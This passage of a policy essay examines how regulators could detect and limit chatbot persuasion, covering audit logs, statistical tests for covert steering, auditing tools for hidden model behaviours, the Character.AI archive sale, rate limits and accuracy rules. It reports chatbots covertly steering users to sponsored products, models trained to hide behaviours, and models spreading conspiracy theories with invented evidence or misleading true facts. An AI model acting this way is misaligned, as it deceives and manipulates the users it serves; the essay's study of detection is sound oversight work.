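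The log needs to include the system prompt because chatbots rarely reveal their instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the transcripts of their 1,500 political chats and found one in which the chatbot disclosed its assigned strategy. Ruth's transcript alone looks like a helpful reply to a nervous saver. An auditor who could also see the instruction to recommend Harbour would have a reason to check how the fund performed in the years the chatbot left out.

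The hash reveals later changes to the log, but not any conversations the company might have dropped before computing the hash. Auditors could test for such omissions by posing as savers and checking that their conversations are in the log.

An auditor who reviewed conversations only after users complained would miss many of those that most needed reviewing. In the book experiment, only 14.6% of the people whom a chatbot covertly steered reported noticing any bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

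Any review of the logs happens after Ruth has read the chatbot's answer. The prospect of an audit may deter a company that could lose its licence, and if a pension transfer takes weeks, a quick review might stop it. A payment to a fraudster or a vote is much harder to undo.

The companion service Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Stored chats can help a family prove such a case, but they can prevent harm only if a person or software reviews them in time.

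### Finding steering in the totals

A single conversation often can't settle whether a chatbot steered someone, because Harbour may really be the right fund for that person. Totals are more informative. When chatbots steered people covertly in the book experiment, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% that random choice would produce. An auditor can test such a gap with

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

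where p is the share of people who chose a sponsored product, p₀ is the share who would have done so without steering, and n is the number of conversations. For 50 conversations,

z = (0.407 − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 3.7

That is about 20 sponsored choices, when the auditor expected 10. Luck alone would produce 20 or more only about once in 1,000 audits. About seven of the 50 users would have noticed any bias, so the auditor could detect steering that most of them missed.

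Weaker steering takes far more data to detect. If it raised the share from 20% to only 25%, the auditor would need nearly 860 conversations for the same z-score. A regulator that audited thousands of companies would also need a stricter threshold, or a few honest ones would look guilty by chance.

To detect steering, though, an auditor must know who the sponsors are and what people would have chosen without it. The experimenters knew both because they had picked the sponsored books at random. Nobody knows what share of savers would choose Harbour without steering, and it might be popular because it suits cautious people.

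The result depends heavily on this baseline. When a chatbot in the experiment listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them 26.8% of the time. If the law allowed paid placement and prohibited only paid persuasion, 26.8% would be the fairer baseline, and the same 50 conversations would give a z-score of only 2.2.

An auditor could estimate the baseline by running the same model on savers' questions without the sales instruction and counting how often it still recommended Harbour. This is a good reason to log the model version and the exact prompt. The method is imperfect because Ruth's second message was a reply to the first chatbot's question, so the auditor would have to simulate her reply to a different chatbot. Removing the instruction also wouldn't remove a preference that the company had trained into the model.

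The wording of transcripts can also provide evidence of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models with open instructions to persuade gave unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions 42 percentage points more often than sponsored ones. When the models were told to be subtle, that gap shrank to 8 points. They also attached caveats to unsponsored books more often, and that gap shrank less, from 55 points to 38. An auditor who looked only for perfunctory descriptions would therefore miss most covert steering, but one who counted caveats might catch it.

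### Software that reads the conversations

People can't read millions of conversations, and only software could step in during one. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) tested how well software could recognise covert selling. They had a language model write 630 conversations in three equal groups. In one group the user asked for a product recommendation, in another the chatbot brought up a product unasked, and in the third there was no selling.

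| Software | Conversations classified correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one example of each type | 86.44% |
| A small program of about 400 megabytes, trained on the other conversations | 78.63% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 65.4% |

Guessing would get a third of them right. The small program is the most interesting of the three because it could run on the user's own device without sending the conversation to anyone.

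As with cloned voices, most alarms would be false if covert selling is rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 in 100 conversations and that software is right 86% of the time on every type of conversation. In 10,000 conversations, it would catch 86 of the 100 covert sales and wrongly flag about 1,400 others, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends a transcript to an auditor, but not if it warns the user during the conversation. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

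Live use is also difficult because the early part of a covert seller's conversation may contain nothing to detect. Deol and colleagues' software classified finished conversations, in which the covert sellers had instructions to drift gradually from casual talk to a recommendation.

The categories are a bigger problem for Ruth because she asked for advice about her pension. The software would file her conversation under requested recommendations, no matter how slanted the answer was.

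Deol and colleagues knew what kind of influence they were looking for. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) addresses the harder problem of finding persuasive techniques that chatbots use without being told to. It also uses synthetic conversations, and it describes work on auditing language models for persuasion as "practically non-existent".

There is more research on finding hidden behaviour in general. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator tries to discover hidden behaviours that models have been trained to have but not disclose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in two sets of these models, the investigator found about 42% to 44% of the hidden behaviours by itself. It found 83% to 91% with a new tool that adjusts the model's internal signals to make its answers more honest. The *AuditBench*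 version of that tool had done slightly worse than no tool, so the gain depends on the details of how the tool is designed.

An auditor needs access to the model's internals to use such a tool, and conversation logs cannot provide that. A regulator that suspects a company of training a preference into its chatbot should therefore demand access to the model as well as the logs.

### What companies and the law already do

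AI companies already search their users' conversations on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using software that rates each conversation and groups similar ones. The researchers could read summaries of the groups without opening the chats. They found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs about reality in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Such problems were more common in conversations about subjects like relationships and health.

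This is encouraging evidence that an audit can be done without strangers reading people's chats. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow influence that built up over weeks. They also usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. Anthropic was examining its own product, and an outside auditor would need a legal right to run the same kind of analysis.

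EU law gives auditors only part of what they would need. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months, but legislators have postponed these rules until December 2027. A chatbot intended to influence how people vote would count as high-risk, but one that sells pensions probably wouldn't. The logs also need not contain full transcripts.

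The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. That right doesn't cover a chatbot on a pension company's own website. Under data protection law, Ruth can ask for a copy of her own conversation, but the company could argue that the chatbot's system prompt isn't her personal data.

California's companion-chatbot law takes a narrower approach. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information. They could show that an operator never refers anyone, but not whether its chatbot pressures lonely people into buying a subscription.

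### The case against keeping logs

Ruth's short conversation includes details about her savings and her fear of crashes. People can tell a companion chatbot far more intimate things, and a legal duty to keep conversations would mean nobody could use the service without leaving a record. Someone who wants to ask about suicidal thoughts, an abortion or their immigration status might decide not to ask. Hackers can steal logs, employees can browse them, and police can demand them. A government could use them to find out who had been asking about a protest, without building its own surveillance system.

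Storing only the AI's half of a conversation can still expose private information about the user. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests letting search engines index the outputs of free chatbots, with personal details removed, so that anyone could look up a suspicious text. It acknowledges that someone might still work out who the user was from the outputs. Ruth's chatbot, for instance, repeated enough of what she had told it to reveal roughly how much she had saved.

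Companies can't always keep a promise to delete chats. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

The dispute over Character.AI's chats shows how quickly control of an archive can change. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the archive includes conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The chats are linked to users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged.

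Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that it would free the new owner from Character.AI's privacy policy and let it ignore deletion requests and resell the data. Character.AI had told users in that policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

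The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. The judge approved the bidder on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Many of the states and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies had earlier asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

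Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million, and that this is not a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the service running and receive the chats so that users can still reach their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

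The company has a point, since users who want to keep their chat histories need someone to hold them. Leaving out minors' data also meets one of the states' main demands. That still leaves around 19 million American accounts, some of which may belong to minors who registered as adults. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) reported that under the agreement signed in November, the company's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed.

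Character.AI kept these chats to run its service, not for an audit, so the case isn't direct evidence against audit logs. Banning audit logs would not have stopped the sale. But a law requiring more companies to keep more conversations for longer would create more archives like this one, and a company's promises about its archive may not hold once the company is gone.

### How to keep less

Much of what an auditor needs, such as the system prompt, the model version and the sponsor list, is the company's own information and contains nothing about users. A law could require companies to keep these records for ten years but delete transcripts after, say, 90 days. This would help with harms that appear slowly. Ruth may not discover that Harbour has cost her £7,800 until she retires, long after the transcript has been deleted, but an auditor could still prove that her chatbot was instructed to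 recommend it.

Ruth could also keep the transcript herself. If the company signed it with its private key and gave her a copy, she could later prove what the chatbot had told her, and the company could delete its own copy. Unlike a watermark, the signature would no longer be valid if anyone changed a figure. This provenance tool would be useful even when the company discloses that the user is talking to a chatbot. But Ruth would have to keep the file safe, and people who don't know that a chatbot misled them may not bother.

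The auditor doesn't need to see transcripts to get totals. It could send the company's system a question, such as how many savers chose Harbour last month, and get back a number. Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If an auditor asks how many savers mentioned depression, and then asks the same about every saver except Ruth, the difference reveals whether she did. The system would have to reject questions about small groups, limit overlapping questions or add a little random error to each answer. None of these measures would spoil a test based on hundreds of conversations.

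An independent custodian could hold encrypted transcripts, with the key split between the custodian and the regulator so that neither could read them alone. If the pension company went bankrupt, it would have no readable archive to sell. But a custodian that served many companies would attract hackers. Splitting the key would also protect people much less against a determined government than against a careless company, because a court could order both holders to hand over their parts.

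Logging rules work best for licensed businesses that talk to customers about money, because they already answer to a regulator and have a lot to lose. The rules are much harder to justify for companion chatbots, where conversations are most intimate, even though influence could build up there over months. For these chatbots, frequent test conversations by auditors and keeping logs for a very short time seem a better starting point than a large archive.

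None of this applies to a fraudster who runs an open model on a private computer and keeps no log. The messaging service may have a copy of the conversation, unless it encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them. A small program on the victim's phone, like the one Deol and colleagues tested, could still read the messages as they arrived, without the cooperation of whoever runs the bot. It would have to recognise fraud as well as selling, and raise far fewer false alarms.

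## Would rate limits or accuracy rules protect users?

Logs help an auditor after the event, and a disclosure gives users a reason to be careful, but neither restricts what a chatbot may write. A rate limit would cap how much an AI may write or how many people it may write to, and an accuracy rule would forbid false claims.

A rate limit can cap at least four different things:

| What the limit caps | Example | What it mainly reduces |
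|---|---|---|
| Length and speed of each reply | 50 words, after a 90-second wait | Strength: how far a conversation moves someone |
| Length of a session | A stop after one hour | Strength, in long conversations |
| Messages per user | 40 messages a day | Strength, where influence builds up over many conversations |
| People contacted per sender | 1,000 new recipients a month | Reach: how many people have the conversation at all |

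Halving either the reach or the strength of persuasion halves its average effect on a population, but some persuaders depend more on reach and others more on strength. A fraudster who texts a million strangers can profit from a chatbot that is only weakly persuasive. The pension company's customers come to its website on their own, so a cap on the number of people it contacts wouldn't affect Ruth's conversation.

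### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The best evidence on capping replies comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, then typed messages to a partner who argued for it. The partner was either a human or one of several AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

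| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
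| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different comparison. On the same basis, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before their coaching.)

The humans had good reasons to try hard. The best four in every group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. With it, they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

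In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

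### Slowing the AI down

Debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a group in which the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

The constrained AI lost 4.2 points of its effect (95% confidence interval, 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%, and only tied with the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. In a different experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions reduced its effect more, by roughly half. A chatbot under this limit would still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker.

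The AI seems to have lost persuasiveness because it delivered less information. Its conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims in each fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they learned each dropped by about 12 points, nearly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. These results agree with the 2025 experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive.

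But persuasion fell much less than the amount of text. Multiplying the average number of turns by the average reply length gives about 1,900 words per conversation without the limit and 350 with it. So the limit cut words by more than 80%, claims by about two-thirds, and persuasion by less than a third. The constrained models made claims almost twice as often, roughly one every 29 words instead of one every 52. A company facing a word limit could presumably do the same by cutting pleasantries.

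The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies they ended up making only four or five. The constrained AI needed about 12 to have the same effect. The number of claims predicts fairly well who persuades more, but someone who argues well can be very persuasive with only a few.

The researchers changed length and delay together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Short replies can hold fewer facts. A 90-second wait gives people time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left less opportunity for that. A follow-up could test long and short replies, each with and without the delay. If short replies alone produced the effect, a law could leave out the delay, which irritates users more.

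### What a limit on replies would cost

Suppose Ruth asks for an explanation of pension transfers that needs 300 words. Under a limit of 51 words every 92 seconds, it would arrive in six instalments over about nine minutes. A student, a translator or someone asking about a drug interaction would wait just as long for an answer of that length. The limit would also presumably weaken honest persuasion, such as a chatbot arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory, because it restricts the amount of argument regardless of quality.

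Lawmakers could limit only chatbots instructed to sell or campaign, but someone would then have to decide which chatbots qualify, and a chatbot's purpose is hard to define.

This limit would also work against provenance tools, because a 55-word reply is too short to need a watermark under the EU's Code of Practice. People rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like. A bot that poses as a human would write short, slow messages anyway, so the limit would barely affect it.

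The limit would need careful drafting. Models obeyed word limits so loosely that the researchers had to reset their targets every day, using

new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the average they wanted, p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the model's average so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest became (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. That is fine for an experiment. But a company that had to meet only an average could keep its routine answers very short and save its words for the sales pitch, so a legal limit would have to apply to every reply.

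### Session limits in companion-chatbot laws

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on how long people talk to companion chatbots, and they have mostly required reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals in eleven American states as of June:

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
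| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Oregon's and Washington's laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. The reminders mainly repeat that the user is talking to an AI. California and Oregon add a suggestion that minors take a break, but Washington does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Most of the state laws exempt customer-service and commerce tools, so the pension company's chatbot wouldn't have to show the reminders under those laws.

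California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Companion chatbots will have to limit children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can change these settings. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

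The law replaces California's three-hour reminders, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, and asking users their age will probably not be enough. This reduces privacy for adults, who may have to submit to a facial age estimate or show identification. Companies must also switch off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. That could reduce a companion's influence more than the time limit does, because a chatbot without long-term memory can't draw on what a child confided last month.

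China's rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, cover adults too. According to the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be growing dependent, they must show a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. They must offer a mode for minors that includes time limits, and they may not keep users talking after they ask to leave. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can suspend a service. Customer service and work assistants are exempt unless they involve a continuing emotional relationship.

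Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two largest chatbot apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed their user-made personas in response to the rules. Removing a whole type of product is a much bigger change than adding a two-hour reminder, and some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Smaller apps kept running, and minors could still get around the age checks by registering with an adult's identity number.

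There seems to be no published test of whether any of these reminders or limits weakens a chatbot's influence. They seem unlikely to prevent persuasion in a single conversation, which can end well before they take effect. The policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, a child could have four before reaching California's one-hour limit and eight in a day, and an adult in China could have eight before the first reminder.

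Time limits make more sense against influence that builds up over months. Most of the AI's effect faded, so a company that wanted to keep someone persuaded would probably have to return to the subject, and time limits would give it fewer chances. But nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and a child who reaches the limit can switch to a different chatbot.

### Limits on messages and on contacts

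Users could easily evade a per-user cap on messages by opening a second account, and the cap would frustrate someone using a chatbot for an afternoon's work. A cap on promotion would be less of a burden. The pension company's chatbot could answer as many questions as Ruth liked but bring up Harbour unprompted only once. Velez and colleagues' hidden-argument chatbot had a similar rule. It could make its case in only one or two sentences per conversation, and it barely changed people's views. The experiment didn't test a more talkative version, so it can't show how much the rule mattered. A cap on promotion also wouldn't help once Ruth asked about Harbour herself.

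A phone network or messaging service can cap how many new people a sender contacts without reading the messages or knowing whether an AI wrote them. So, unlike limits on replies and sessions, this cap works even against a fraudster who runs a private model.

Fraudsters can evade the cap by opening more accounts, so it protects people only if accounts are expensive. In the invented example of the fraudster who takes £340,000 from a million texts, each text earns 34 pence on average. An account limited to 1,000 recipients is therefore worth £340 to the fraudster, and one limited to 100 is worth £34. If a new account costs less than it is worth, the fraud is still profitable. Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but they also make it harder for honest people to stay anonymous.

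Some honest senders need to reach many people, such as a health service reminding patients about vaccinations. Exempting messages to people who have agreed to receive them would cover most of these senders. Political campaigns would object more strongly, because they deliberately text strangers and a cap would favour candidates who can pay for television instead. A cap would still fit the evidence on politics reasonably well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so in mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how good it is.

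### Requiring accuracy

Rate limits restrict true and false arguments alike, whereas an accuracy rule would restrict only the false ones. A set of experiments suggests that even a crude accuracy rule has a large effect.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. The prompts allowed the chatbot to lie, except in the third experiment, where they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

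| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbots were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant, who thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49% confidence to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. (A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, brought this down to 10%.)

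The instruction to be accurate cut the promotion effect by roughly two-thirds and did not significantly weaken the debunking. It is a much better safeguard than a limit on replies because it hinders honest persuaders very little.

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory. In about 15% of cases it did not really argue for the theory, often because the facts it had started to present led it to argue the other way, and belief then fell by 14.4 points. But by their own figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by 7.6 points, about 64% of its usual 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4.3 points of the reduction, and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the remaining 3. This split is rough, because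 the model may have refused most often on the least plausible theories.

Users are poor at noticing inaccurate claims, so someone else has to enforce accuracy. People who heard GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more informative and less adversarial, than people who heard it argue against one. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

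In the first experiment, telling people that the chatbot had misled them and rebutting its false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. If an audit found that a company's chatbot had misled users, contacting them with corrections might therefore undo much of the damage. Participants received the correction immediately, though, whereas an audit might take months.

### Arguments that are true and misleading

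Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false, although the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, or put two facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief still rose by about 5 points.

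A fact-checker tests one statement at a time and so misses paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Everything Ruth's chatbot told her about Harbour was true, but it misled her by leaving out the fund's bad years.

An accuracy rule would probably protect Ruth less than it protected the people in the experiment, because there are many true arguments for an ordinary pension fund. About 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model that had to stick to the facts soon ran short of good arguments for them and sometimes stopped making the case.

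A stronger rule would require a chatbot to give the main drawbacks of anything it recommends. This is workable for pensions, because a regulator can list the facts that matter, such as charges, long-run returns and any guarantees the saver would give up. It would be far harder in politics, because supporters and opponents of a policy disagree about which facts are relevant. An official who settled that question for every chatbot would have great power over public debate. An accuracy rule has some of this problem too, since somebody must decide which claims are false, although invented evidence is usually easy to identify.

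### Who could enforce the rules

A developer can build an accuracy rule into a model so that the rule applies whatever an operator writes in the system prompt. GPT-5.2 already behaved this way in the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, though newer versions may behave differently. An operator who wanted a dishonest chatbot could have picked one of those models, so a single developer's policy protects only that developer's users. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, as it had for the GPT-4o variant in the first experiment, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can retrain it without involving the developer.

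Developers could also enforce some rate limits by capping reply length or the number of messages an account can generate. But a developer sees only the operator's account, so if the operator copies the text into a thousand messaging accounts, only the messaging service can count the recipients.

From 1 January 2027, a New York law will ban companion chatbots from flattering children, encouraging them to keep secrets, or suggesting that the chatbots are real people with emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). This addresses manipulation more directly than a timer does, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. It isn't clear how much praise for a child's homework counts as flattery.

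The EU's ban on manipulative techniques covers users of all ages and could reach the pension company. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft, and the final Article 5 of the AI Act keeps its main tests. A regulator must show that an AI system:

- used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- aimed to distort people's behaviour, or did distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
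- led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- caused significant harm, or was likely to.

None of these tests concerns the number of words, hours or recipients, so the ban is little use for enforcing a rate limit. It is more useful for enforcing an accuracy rule. If the chatbot invented Harbour's returns, the transcript would clearly show the deception, and Ruth could not have made an informed decision. If it left out Harbour's bad years, the company could reply that no salesperson mentions everything. The regulator would then have to prove that the omission was a deliberate technique, that Ruth would otherwise have stayed in her old fund, and that her loss counts as significant harm.
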